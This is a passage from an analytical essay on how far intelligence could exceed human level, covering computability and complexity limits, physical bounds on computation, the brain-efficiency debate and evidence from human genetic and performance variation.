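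The original bound still holds despite this objection, at least under its own assumptions. A mind that runs on a computer is a program, and AIXI scores at least as high as any program on the same measure. But AIXI is defined as if computation took no time or energy, while a mind inside the world uses both at every step.

### A test based on compression

Zenil's definition of superintelligence, a system that predicts everything predictable, comes from the same theory, and his group has turned it into a test. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) estimates the complexity of short sequences by running a very large number of tiny programs and recording their output. A sequence that many of the programs print counts as simple. This method picks up patterns that ordinary statistics can miss. For instance, the string 11011100101 is the numbers one to five written in binary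 without spaces, though it looks irregular.

In one experiment, three AI forecasting models had to predict the last digit of a string of 0s and 1s. On random strings they all got about half right, which is the best any agent could expect. On strings with a hidden rule, Lag-Llama got 70% right, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached 50%. An agent that found the rule could have scored higher than all three.

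Chatbots had to write formulas or programs to reproduce a sequence of numbers. As the sequences got more complex, the answers got longer and less orderly, until the models just repeated the sequence. Gemini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 did fairly well, and models from Meta and Mistral did worse. New versions often scored lower than the ones they replaced. In his interview with Nautilus, Zenil took this as a sign that developers tune their models to tests based on human intelligence. *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence*, from King's College London, describes the leading models as still far from general intelligence or superintelligence.

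I'd be careful with that conclusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 both came out in 2024, and much stronger models have followed. For the binary strings, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues used their own method as the gold standard, so the other systems could hardly beat it. They also say they wouldn't necessarily expect people to do well. A low score is therefore evidence that systems could do better than those models on this kind of puzzle, but not evidence about how much better than people they could do. Zenil himself told Nautilus that researchers who expect pattern matching and more data to be enough are "more right than I believed at the beginning".

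### Questions that no program can answer

AIXI cannot be computed because that would require solving the halting problem, which is to determine whether a running program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every other program. If such a checker existed, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will loop. The checker would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

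Kurt Gödel had found a related limit in mathematics a few years earlier. For any consistent list of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic and that a program could write out, some true statements about whole numbers don't follow from the axioms. Mathematicians can add one of those statements as a new axiom, but other true statements still won't follow from the longer list.

Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that a superintelligence almost certainly couldn't get round these limits with exotic physics, such as a computer made of black holes. As far as anyone knows, everything in the universe obeys quantum mechanics. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. Exotic physics might therefore speed up some computations, but it wouldn't make the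 halting problem solvable. This claim about the physical world is well supported but not proved.

Turing's and Gödel's theorems are the firmest upper bounds on intelligence, but they rule out little. Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. People can still settle particular cases. In 2024 an online collaboration settled a famous one by proving that a Turing machine with five states and two symbols, if it halts when started on a blank tape, does so within 47,176,870 steps. People also apply the theorems too broadly. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and his colleagues used them to argue that nobody could in general guarantee control of a superintelligence, but Fox finds that the reasoning doesn't carry over to every trait we might want to check. And since people face the same limits, the theorems give us no reason to think that a better mind would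 be only a little better than ours.

### Problems that take too long

Many more problems can be solved in principle but would take too long to solve in practice. There are 181,440 round trips through ten towns, and about 61 quadrillion through twenty. A driver who wants a route shorter than 500 kilometres may have to search for a long time, but checking a suggested route only requires adding up the distances.

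P is the set of yes-or-no problems that a program can always solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the set of problems for which every "yes" has evidence that a program can check that fast, like the driver's route. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains that nobody yet knows whether the two sets are the same. Most computer scientists think they are different. If they are, no mind with a conventional computer can solve every case of the driver's problem quickly. If they turned out to be equal, and somebody found a practical method for solving NP problems, finding a mathematical proof might be not much harder than checking one, and the ceiling on a great deal of thinking would be far higher than most experts expect.

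The best argument I know from complexity for a low ceiling is that, on some problems, even a huge increase in computing power helps very little. Suppose the work required by the best method for some planning problem doubles with every extra item. A computer a million times faster can then handle only about 20 more items in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million.

But it assumes that we already know the best method, and recent events have cast doubt on that kind of assumption. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from the 1990s, concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver gets a list of conditions such as "switch 1 is up, or switch 5 is down, or switch 9 is up" and has to say whether some setting of the switches satisfies them all. According to the hypothesis, the time this takes in the worst case must grow exponentially with the number of switches. Hundreds of papers rely on it to show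 that other problems are hard. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a method faster than the hypothesis allows, though not fast enough to put 3-SAT in P. Anthropic made a similar claim. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that week that the proof-checking program Lean had accepted OpenAI's argument, but that outside experts had not yet examined it. If the argument holds up, anyone who relied on the hypothesis for an upper bound set the ceiling too low.

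Other recent results, if correct, do establish limits. Take a table with *a* and *b* in its top row and *c* and *d* below them. Its determinant is *ad* − *bc* and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For large tables, both contain an enormous number of terms. The determinant has a shortcut, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has none. Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of this on 23 November 2026. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains that, according to the proofs, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The best known method takes about 2^*n* operations for a table with *n* rows, far more than this proven minimum. The proofs do not settle whether P equals NP. Three independent checking programs had accepted Anthropic's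 proof, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, but there was no record yet of a full review by mathematicians.

Root.cz also describes two claims from OpenAI in which the upper and lower bounds meet. One concerns the fast Fourier transform, which phones and medical scanners use to process signals. For over sixty years the standard method has taken about *n* log *n* steps for *n* numbers. OpenAI says that about *n*√(log *n*) steps are enough and that no method can do better in a standard model of such computations. For a million numbers, that would mean four to five times fewer steps, ignoring constant factors that might cancel the gain on real machines. If OpenAI is right, two generations of experts missed a possible improvement to one of the most heavily used algorithms in the world. The other claim is an exact limit on how fast anyone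 can multiply large matrices.

### Good enough answers

The essayist Gwern Branwen answers the complexity argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Like Genewein and colleagues, he points out that hardness results usually concern the worst case. He adds that they also apply to people, so they don't limit how far a machine could outperform us.

The puzzles with switches are a good example. In Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, Ryan Williams of MIT, one of the experts OpenAI asked to examine its proof, says that for puzzles with conditions of any length, nobody knows a method that is much faster in the worst case than trying every setting. Yet engineers solve such puzzles "all the time in practice", for instance to check that a design works as intended.

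In the travelling salesman problem, finding an excellent route can be much easier than proving that no shorter one exists. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so even a perfect mind could have saved at most 69 units, or less than 0.01%. Proving that Helsgaun's route was the shortest possible took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer, but a delivery company could have used the route without waiting for the proof.

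Some problems are harder. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes another of OpenAI's claimed proofs, this one of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture has consequences for problems such as splitting a crowd between two rooms to separate as many pairs of enemies as possible. A well-known method always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best split would. If the conjecture is true and P differs from NP, no fast method can guarantee a larger share. This proof has passed Lean's checks too, but hardly anyone understood it when Aaronson wrote about it in October 2026.

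So approximation has limits too, and Branwen's reply works better in some cases than in others. But 87.8% is the method's guarantee for the hardest possible crowd. The method often does much better on an ordinary crowd, and the theorem doesn't establish how much another mind could improve on that.

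## Physical limits on computing and the efficiency of the brain

Complexity theory studies how many steps it takes to solve a problem. The number of steps a machine can take in an hour depends on its energy, temperature and size. Physicists have found limits on this number that hold whatever parts the machine is made from, so they apply to any mind that thinks by computing.

### Five limits on any computer

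| Limit | What it restricts | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer | Heat given off for each bit erased | At least *kT* ln 2 |
| Margolus-Levitin | Operations per second | At most 2*E*/π*ħ* |
| Bremermann | Bits that a given mass can process per second | At most *mc*²/*h* |
| Bekenstein | Bits that fit in a region | At most 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2) |
| Speed of light | Time for a signal to cross the machine | At least 2*R*/*c* |

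*T* is the temperature in kelvins, *E* the energy, *m* the mass, *R* the radius and *c* the speed of light. Boltzmann's constant, *k*, converts temperature into energy. Planck's constant, *h*, sets the scale of quantum effects, and *ħ* is *h*/2π.

Landauer's limit is the minimum heat a computer must give off when it erases a bit, which means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. The old value can no longer be recovered from the computer, but under the laws of physics information can't be destroyed, so it passes into the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. Swapping 0 for 1 and 1 for 0 has no such minimum, because a second swap restores the original. Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, recalls that John von Neumann guessed in the 1950s that every logical step must give off this much heat. Rolf Landauer showed that only irreversible steps must, and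 in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done with reversible steps alone. A reversible computer could therefore run on far less energy than Landauer's limit suggests, though it would still need energy to correct its errors.

The Margolus-Levitin limit sets a maximum speed for computation. Flipping a bit requires a physical system to move into a state clearly different from the one it was in, and quantum mechanics lets a system with more energy do this sooner. Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in the 1960s, which is exactly a quarter of the Margolus-Levitin limit for the same mass. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty principle, so the later limit is safer to use.

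### A kilogram of computer

Lloyd calculates the physical limits of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass became usable energy, it would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 2 × 10³¹ bits. It would also be a plasma at some 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the sun.

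He also gives a lower estimate for a computer that doesn't convert its matter into energy. A kilogram of matter contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and flipped it 10¹⁵ times a second, the computer would perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

Dividing the energy among more parts doesn't change the total computing speed, because each part slows down in proportion. But the speed of light affects which problems the machine suits. Each bit could flip about ten billion times while a signal crosses the one-litre computer, so distant parts mostly have to work independently. Squeezing the computer shortens the crossing until, in the extreme case, it becomes a black hole, where a signal crosses in about the time a bit takes to flip. But a one-kilogram black hole would hold only about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits and would evaporate in 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

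These are upper bounds, and Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone can reach them. Some are much looser than others. Bekenstein's formula allows the one-litre computer about 10⁴² bits, tens of billions of times more than Lloyd's estimate, which he based on how much information hot radiation could hold. A later paper, *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, argues that gravity lowers Lloyd's speed limit by a factor of a thousand for parallel computation and a billion for serial computation.

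### Twenty watts at body temperature

The human brain runs on about 20 watts at 37°C, or 310 kelvins. At that temperature, erasing one bit costs at least

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Twenty watts is 20 joules a second. At a minimum of 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, a brain, or any other computer with the same power and temperature, can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

We can compare this with Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing would be enough to do the brain's work. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives the estimate in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Carlsmith thinks each neuron fires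 between once every ten seconds and once a second, so synapses receive between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals a second. If each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, a computer would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

The limit of 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's middle figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, because the number of bits erased per floating point operation depends on the machine. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note, offers a rough conversion for computers that don't use reversible steps. Adding two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result erases 8 bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more, so each operation erases about ten bits. At that rate, 20 watts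 could support up to 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. This is 700,000 times Carlsmith's middle figure, 7,000 times his highest and 70 million times his lowest.

Even with the units sorted out, the ratio doesn't tell us how much of its energy the brain wastes. Carlsmith's own summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), explains why with an analogy. Someone who wants to build a brick bridge studies a steel one and calculates that 100,000 bricks would be enough to do the same job, but a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s may be enough to match the brain but much more than the best possible program would need.

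### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, which is close to the 700,000 above. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) argues that the true gap is about a factor of ten, because Landauer's formula leaves out most of the energy a working computer needs.

Cannell argues that a switch using only the minimum energy would fail about half the time, and that a dependable one needs around fifty times as much. He thinks a signal also needs a further input of energy for roughly every nanometre it travels, which comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt for all the brain's wiring. Synapses seem to work with graded signals rather than 0s and 1s, and he calculates that a fairly precise multiplication done this way takes about 100,000 charged particles. This adds another 0.1 to 1 watt across the brain.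 The total is not far below the 10 watts he estimates the brain uses.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, disputes each of these energy requirements. A reliable bit has to hold more energy, but the computer can recover most of it when it erases the bit. Computation doesn't have to use graded signals. Cannell's multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts, while a digital multiplication could in principle take less than a third of an electronvolt. Moving information requires no minimum amount of energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and superconducting wires or beams of light could come closer to that than nerves do.

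In the discussion under the reply, Cannell said he had meant only conventional computers, which throw away the energy in each bit, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. He doubts that reversible computers will be practical soon. His clarification settles most of the argument about the ceiling, because both sides now accept that physics permits machines much more efficient than the brain. They still disagree about what engineers will manage to build.

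Even Cannell's narrower claim is open to an objection about wires. In the discussion of *Brain Efficiency*, one reader pointed to an ordinary network cable that carries ten billion bits a second each way over 100 metres, using 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) to move a bit one millimetre, whereas Cannell's model gives 10 to 100. His figure therefore can't be a general minimum for copper wire. But the cable is far thicker than a nerve fibre or a wire on a chip, so it doesn't show that a brain could match its efficiency in the same space.

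Cannell also argued that a smaller brain would overheat. He calculated that a brain with a tenth of the radius and the same power would reach about 900°C if it lost heat only by radiation. Readers objected that neither brains nor chips cool themselves mainly by radiation. One reader calculated that fast-flowing water in pipes with a total cross-section of 100 square centimetres could remove 400 megawatts of heat.

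### Energy per step and everything else

Even if Cannell is right that no conventional machine can do a brain's basic operations with much less energy than a brain uses, a machine could still out-think a brain by using more energy, working faster or having a better method.

A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Even if its chips needed a thousand times as much energy per operation as neurons, it could still perform as many operations as 5,000 brains. A reader of *Brain Efficiency* made a comparison with flight, in which birds travel a long way on few calories, but a plane gets from New York to London sooner because it can burn jet fuel.

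Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second and chips tick about a billion times, but Cannell points out that this doesn't mean a chip can think a million times faster than a brain. A 2021 graphics chip had roughly enough processing power for a brain-sized network, but less than a thousandth of the memory. A thousand of these chips together could hold the network and run a thousand copies of it at normal speed. They could not run one copy a thousand times faster, because they would spend most of their time moving data.

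This is a real obstacle to speed superintelligence on chips of that design, but much less of one on hardware that, like the brain, keeps memory and processing in the same place. Cannell calculates that such a machine would use 10 watts at the brain's speed and 10 kilowatts, about as much as a powerful electric shower, at a thousand times that speed. By his figures, a mathematician's mind running at a thousand times human speed would be hard to cool but would not need an unusual amount of power.

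Faster parts also allow different methods. Each stage of processing in the brain takes around ten milliseconds, so the brain can run only about a hundred stages in sequence per second. A hypothetical method of recognising images might need far fewer operations in total, but a thousand of them in sequence. A brain would take ten seconds to recognise each image this way, so evolution would never have settled on the method, but a chip could run all the stages in microseconds. The brain may therefore be close to the best design possible with slow parts, while faster parts would allow a much better one.

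The choice of method can affect efficiency more than everything else combined. Someone who takes a minute to multiply two three-digit numbers in their head uses about 1,200 joules of brain energy, enough at Landauer's limit to erase 4 × 10²³ bits. A simple circuit needs perhaps a thousand erasures for the same multiplication. Cannell accepts that brains are bad at large multiplications, but says he is judging them on tasks that mattered in evolution, such as seeing. He also leaves out the methods that people learn, including those they use to discover theories of physics. A superintelligence would be most interesting on tasks that depend on such methods, so the brain's efficiency at vision is weak evidence about how much better than people it could be at them.

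### Bigger, smaller or faster neurons

Energy and wiring limit how capable a brain made of neurons could get. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes research showing that enlarging the brain, shrinking its cells, or speeding up their signals would each soon cause a problem elsewhere.

Signals have further to travel in a larger brain, and communication already takes 80% of the energy that the human cortex uses. Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster, but doubling a fibre's width adds only about 40% to its speed while doubling its energy use.

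If a brain were twice as wide as ours in every direction and signals still crossed it in the same time, its long fibres would have to be twice as long and four times as thick, so each would take up 32 times the space (2 × 4 × 4). The whole brain would have only eight times the space (2 × 2 × 2), so even with no more long fibres than before, they would fill four times as large a share of it. The neuroscientist Jan Karbowski says that if the bundle connecting the two hemispheres grew enough to keep the crossing time the same, it would push them apart and cancel the benefit. Larger brains instead have relatively fewer long connections and slower communication.

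Shrinking neurons would bring them closer together, as has happened to some extent in primates. But neurons produce their signals with ion channels, tiny valves that heat can open at random. A thick fibre has so many channels that one accidental opening makes no difference. Simon Laughlin of Cambridge and his colleagues calculated in 2005 and 2007 that in a fibre less than about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest fibres probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than a hundred. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often but would take more energy to operate.

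Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit to what brains can do. He expects diminishing returns, with each addition requiring more resources and helping less. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, which concerns living cells that need energy and cooling inside a head. Scientific American points out that engineers can abandon a design that has reached its limits, whereas evolution is restricted to modifying existing parts.

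The gain from replacing neurons with electronic parts could be very large. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second and cross a brain in roughly a millisecond. Signals in a computer's wires travel at about half the speed of light, so in a millisecond they could cross a machine 150 kilometres wide.

### Forethought's 32 orders of magnitude

Forethought has tried to estimate how far AI could improve before it reaches physical limits. It measures progress in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. If a new method does with one chip what used to take ten, effective compute has risen tenfold.

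| Source of improvement | Factor | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 10¹² | Training becomes 10⁵ times more efficient, which would match human learning, and then 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times more efficient again |
| Better chips | 10⁶ | Chips reach Landauer's limit, with ten bits erased per operation |
| More chips, powered on Earth | 10⁵ | AI's share of electricity rises a hundredfold, and solar power raises the total supply 3,000-fold |
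| More chips, powered in space | A further 10⁹ | Solar collectors capture all of the sun's light |

These factors multiply to 10³². Forethought deliberately leaves out regulation and other human constraints, and it calls the work a rough research note that it has limited confidence in.

The figure for chips has the firmest basis. Current chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, and Landauer's limit would allow about 3 × 10¹⁹. Forethought thinks existing kinds of chip could improve only about 200-fold, so any further gain would need a different technology. Reversible computing might exceed 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.

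The figure for software is much less certain, and it isn't really a physical limit. Forethought assumes that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32 years. It compares this with 10²⁹ for GPT-6, a guess about a model that OpenAI had not yet released, and gets a gap of 10⁵. The gap would be 10⁷ if the brain's work needs only 10¹³ FLOP/s, the low end of Carlsmith's range, and 10³ at the high end. The comparison also assumes that one operation in GPT-6 is as useful as one in a brain. Forethought allows a further factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ for better training data and for methods that improve on the brain's, and takes the middle of the resulting range.

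The last factor, from space, would make it easier to add many minds than to improve one. Collectors surrounding the sun at the Earth's distance would form a shell 300 million kilometres across. A signal would take over 16 minutes to cross it, so computers on opposite sides could work together only on problems they could split into parts and work on separately for long periods.

### From computation to intelligence

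The game of Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. Lloyd estimated that the universe may have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations in its history, so no computer will ever examine every position. But perfect play might not require examining them all. In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing counters from piles, and a player can find the perfect move with a little arithmetic on the sizes of the piles, however many positions there are. Go may have no such shortcut, but the limit on operations doesn't rule one out.

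A physical limit on computation sets an upper bound on intelligence only if reaching a certain level of performance takes at least a certain amount of computation, whatever method the mind uses. For most tasks, nobody has proved anything close to this.

Eray Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, tries to connect the physical limits on computing to learning. He considers a machine that starts with no knowledge and searches for the program behind its observations. Each extra bit in the program doubles the search, so with the roughly 10¹²⁰ (about 2³⁹⁹) operations that the universe has performed, the machine could be sure of finding a program only if it were shorter than about 400 bits, or fifty typed characters. People have written far longer programs by building on what they already knew, which Özkural also considers essential, so his result limits blind search rather than minds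 in general.

Forethought's 10³² doesn't imply a very high ceiling either, without a premise about how much results improve with extra computation. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody can give a definitive answer for AI. If abilities grew in proportion to effective compute, they would also grow by a factor of 10³². If each equal improvement needed ten times as much compute as the one before, that increase in compute would produce 32 improvements. On the earlier planning problem, where a millionfold increase added about 20 items, it would add about 106.

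## What differences among humans and other animals show

Nobody can work out from physics alone how much better a mind would think with more computation. People and other animals offer another kind of evidence, because their abilities differ greatly even though their brains are made of much the same parts.

The best-known attempt to use these differences is a line that Eliezer Yudkowsky draws in his lectures to represent intelligence. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he marks a mouse near the left end, then a chimpanzee, then a "village idiot" and Einstein almost side by side, and the line continues far to the right of them. Yudkowsky argues that the two men are very close "in the space of brain designs", since both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein seems to be at the top of the scale because in everyday life we compare people only with other people. The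 cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected when Yudkowsky showed the picture at a conference in 2006, saying that Einstein should be far off to the right.

Yudkowsky is right that people are very alike, but the three brain parts he lists don't show this, because chimpanzees have them too. Genetic comparisons are better evidence. Two people differ at about one DNA position in a thousand, while a person and a chimpanzee differ at about one in a hundred, according to the physicist Stephen Hsu's *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014).

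The right-hand part of the line has no such support. Yudkowsky fills it with planet-sized brains, godlike computers and other minds from science fiction, and he admits that arguing from fiction is a fallacy. His picture illustrates the idea that intelligence could go far beyond the human level but isn't evidence for it.

### How wide the human range is

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that people differ a great deal if we compare their performance instead of their brains. William Shockley found in 1957 that the best researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. Even in running, where bodies are nearly identical in design, the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners.

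AI Impacts also looks at how long programs took to get from weak human play to the best. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for the world champion, a gap at which the beginner should expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. Programs needed roughly forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800. Go took around 25 years. In draughts, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, but none beat a top player until 1994. On the quiz show Jeopardy, a program took only two or three years, though it started at the level of weaker champions.

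Other measurements make the human range look narrow. In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best person in a thousand with the worst on abilities that have real units, such as running speed. The best was usually only two or three times as good as the worst.

Shockley's explanation of his own finding shows how both can be true. He thought publishing research took about eight abilities, including choosing a good problem, recognising a result and writing it up, and that their effects multiply. Someone who is 50% better at each of the eight would publish about 25 times as much (1.5⁸). By the same arithmetic, a mind twice as good as a person at each step would produce 256 times as much, unless it had to wait for experiments or money.

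Newer tests also make the human range look narrower than the board games did. According to *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, AI models passed average people on technical and scientific benchmarks in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in 2025. One reader objected to these labels because average people and experts still have jobs. The time AI takes to cross the range also depends on how fast developers are moving, and they now have far more money and computing power than the early chess programmers did, so we can't infer the width of the range from the number of years alone.

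AI Impacts explicitly says that it doesn't address how far intelligence could rise above the human level. Its evidence is about how wide the range of human ability is compared with the range below it. A wide human range doesn't imply that there is room above it. At tic-tac-toe, for example, people range from hopeless to perfect, so nothing could outperform the best human players.

### Broken cars and working ones

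*Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Katja Grace's 2015 essay for AI Impacts, compares people to a yard full of rocket cars to explain why such similar brains perform so differently. The cars look almost the same, but some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow one might have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic could fix in an afternoon, but an inventor whose first home-made car is just as slow may still be two centuries of work away from a rocket car.

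Grace suggests that intelligence may vary among people for a similar reason. Each generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection slowly removes them. The two processes balance at some level of damage, so some people will always have more damage than others, however hard or easy it is to improve the design.

She uses this to argue against forecasts that AI will pass quickly through the human range, but it also affects what we can infer about the ceiling. If most of the differences come from damage, Einstein had the ordinary human design with unusually little damage, so we can learn little from his achievements about other designs. His achievements don't show the limit of the human design either, because nobody is free of damage. Hsu tried to estimate how capable a person without any damage would be.

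### A person with no harmful variants

Hsu estimates that people differ at about 10,000 places in their DNA that affect intelligence. Each has a tiny effect, and the rarer version is usually slightly harmful. If only a few genes mattered, each would change IQ by many points and researchers would have found them easily. The figure of 10,000 is very rough because Hsu had data on only a few thousand people, and the signal he was looking for was smaller than the noise.

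In Hsu's simplified model, an average person has 1,000 harmful variants, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread in a group, is about 33 variants. Someone with 900 is therefore three standard deviations above average in intelligence, roughly the top person in 700, and someone with 1,100 is equally far below. Hsu puts the mathematician John von Neumann at perhaps six standard deviations above average, which would leave him with about 800 harmful variants.

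If the effects add up, a person with no harmful variants would be about 30 standard deviations above average (1,000 ÷ 33). Hsu gives a figure of 100 because his formula doesn't account for how rare the harmful versions are. It fits a population in which both versions are equally common, so that the average person has 5,000 harmful variants and the standard deviation is 50. But judging by Hsu's own data, most harmful versions are probably rare. Either figure would put this person far beyond von Neumann.

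Hsu has good reasons to think that the effects of gene variants roughly add up among people alive today. Identical twins raised apart have IQs that correlate at 0.77. Siblings raised apart share about half as much of the DNA that varies between people, and their IQs correlate about half as strongly, at 0.38. Models that add up the effects of variants also predict cows' milk yields well. Genes may interact in complicated ways, but few people have any given pair of uncommon variants. If two variants each occur in one person in ten, only one person in a hundred has both.

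Nearly everyone in the model has between 900 and 1,100 harmful variants, and almost any curve looks straight over a range that short. Suppose that removing a variant helps less as fewer remain, in proportion to the number left. Between 1,000 and 900 variants, the benefit of each removal would fall by only a tenth, which researchers could easily miss. Yet removing all of them would then raise intelligence by 15 standard deviations instead of 30. If removals stopped helping at 700 variants, the total gain would be nine standard deviations. Data on people alive today can't show which of these is right.

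Hsu points out that breeders have taken plants and animals far beyond anything found in the wild. After more than a hundred generations of selection, a maize strain bred for high oil content and another bred for low differed by 32 of the original standard deviations, though neither had moved that far from where it started. Wild hens lay about one egg a month, and farm hens lay almost one a day. Extrapolation can therefore work far beyond the original range, but the hens also show how it can fail. A hen needs about a day to form an egg, so breeders can't get much beyond one a day with that kind of hen, however many favourable genes they combine. Wild hens were so far below this limit that breeders could not have inferred it from egg counts alone. Human intelligence may have a similar hidden limit, perhaps from the energy and wiring that neurons need.

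Genes also affect intelligence partly through experience, which *The distance between genotype and human intelligence is long* describes as a much bigger complication for IQ than for height. A child who likes puzzles gets harder puzzles, more books and more demanding classes. Part of the benefit of her genes therefore depends on her schooling, and no school has ever taught anyone 15 standard deviations above average.

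Better surroundings can raise performance without any change in genes. Hsu notes that raw scores on some intelligence tests rose by about two standard deviations over the last century, while schooling and nutrition improved. This suggests that most people in 1900 would have scored well below their potential on those tests.

### What an IQ of 1,000 would mean

In the Nautilus article *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, Hsu converts his 100 standard deviations into "more than 1,000 IQ points". The blog post *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) mocks him for using a number he can't explain.

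The criticism of the 1,000 figure is fair, because IQ scores only rank people against one another. Each standard deviation counts for 15 points, so a score of 130 means the person did better than about 98% of others. By the same conversion, the top person among the roughly 100 billion who have ever lived would score about 200. A score of 1,000 would belong to one person in about 10⁷⁸⁴, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. We can infer from the score how rare such a person would be, but not what they could do.

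Hsu concedes that IQ may have no meaning in this range. He could still describe the person precisely without it, as somebody with the favourable version at every place in the genome that matters. He imagines this person might combine nearly perfect recall, very fast calculation and several trains of thought at once. Some of these abilities have better support than the IQ number, because people have shown them. Von Neumann, for example, recited the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* for ten or fifteen minutes when a colleague tested his memory. But nobody knows whether one brain could have all of these abilities at full strength, or how much they would add to the person's work.

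### The first species to build a civilisation

*How Smart Are Humans?* describes a common argument that intelligence must vary over a very wide range, because people build computers and spacecraft and other animals don't. By this argument, it would be surprising if people happened to be at the top. The post then offers a scenario in which AI doesn't end up much more intelligent than we are.

One weakness of the argument is that it compares engineers who build spacecraft, who have inherited a great deal of knowledge, with chimpanzees, who have inherited very little. Perhaps a modest improvement in language and learning let our ancestors start accumulating knowledge, and that knowledge produced most of the gap. If so, another improvement of the same size might achieve much less, because people can already pass on what they learn.

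Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Our ancestors became more intelligent gradually, over millions of years, and started a civilisation as soon as they were intelligent enough. Civilisation then grew much faster than evolution could change their brains, so we should expect to be close to the minimum intelligence needed to start one.

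Even if Bostrom is right about how little intelligence a civilisation needs, we can't infer from that how much intelligence is possible. The Wrights' first aeroplane was also close to the minimum needed to fly. Its best flight in 1903 covered 260 metres, and nobody could have worked out from that distance that planes would one day cross oceans.

People started farming independently in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas within the last 12,000 years or so. Their ancestors had parted tens of thousands of years earlier, so they probably all inherited the necessary ability from before then. If it existed 50,000 years ago, people had it for almost 40,000 years, or about 1,500 generations, before they farmed. Maize breeders transformed their crop in only about a hundred generations, so evolution had time to carry people well past the minimum ability farming requires.

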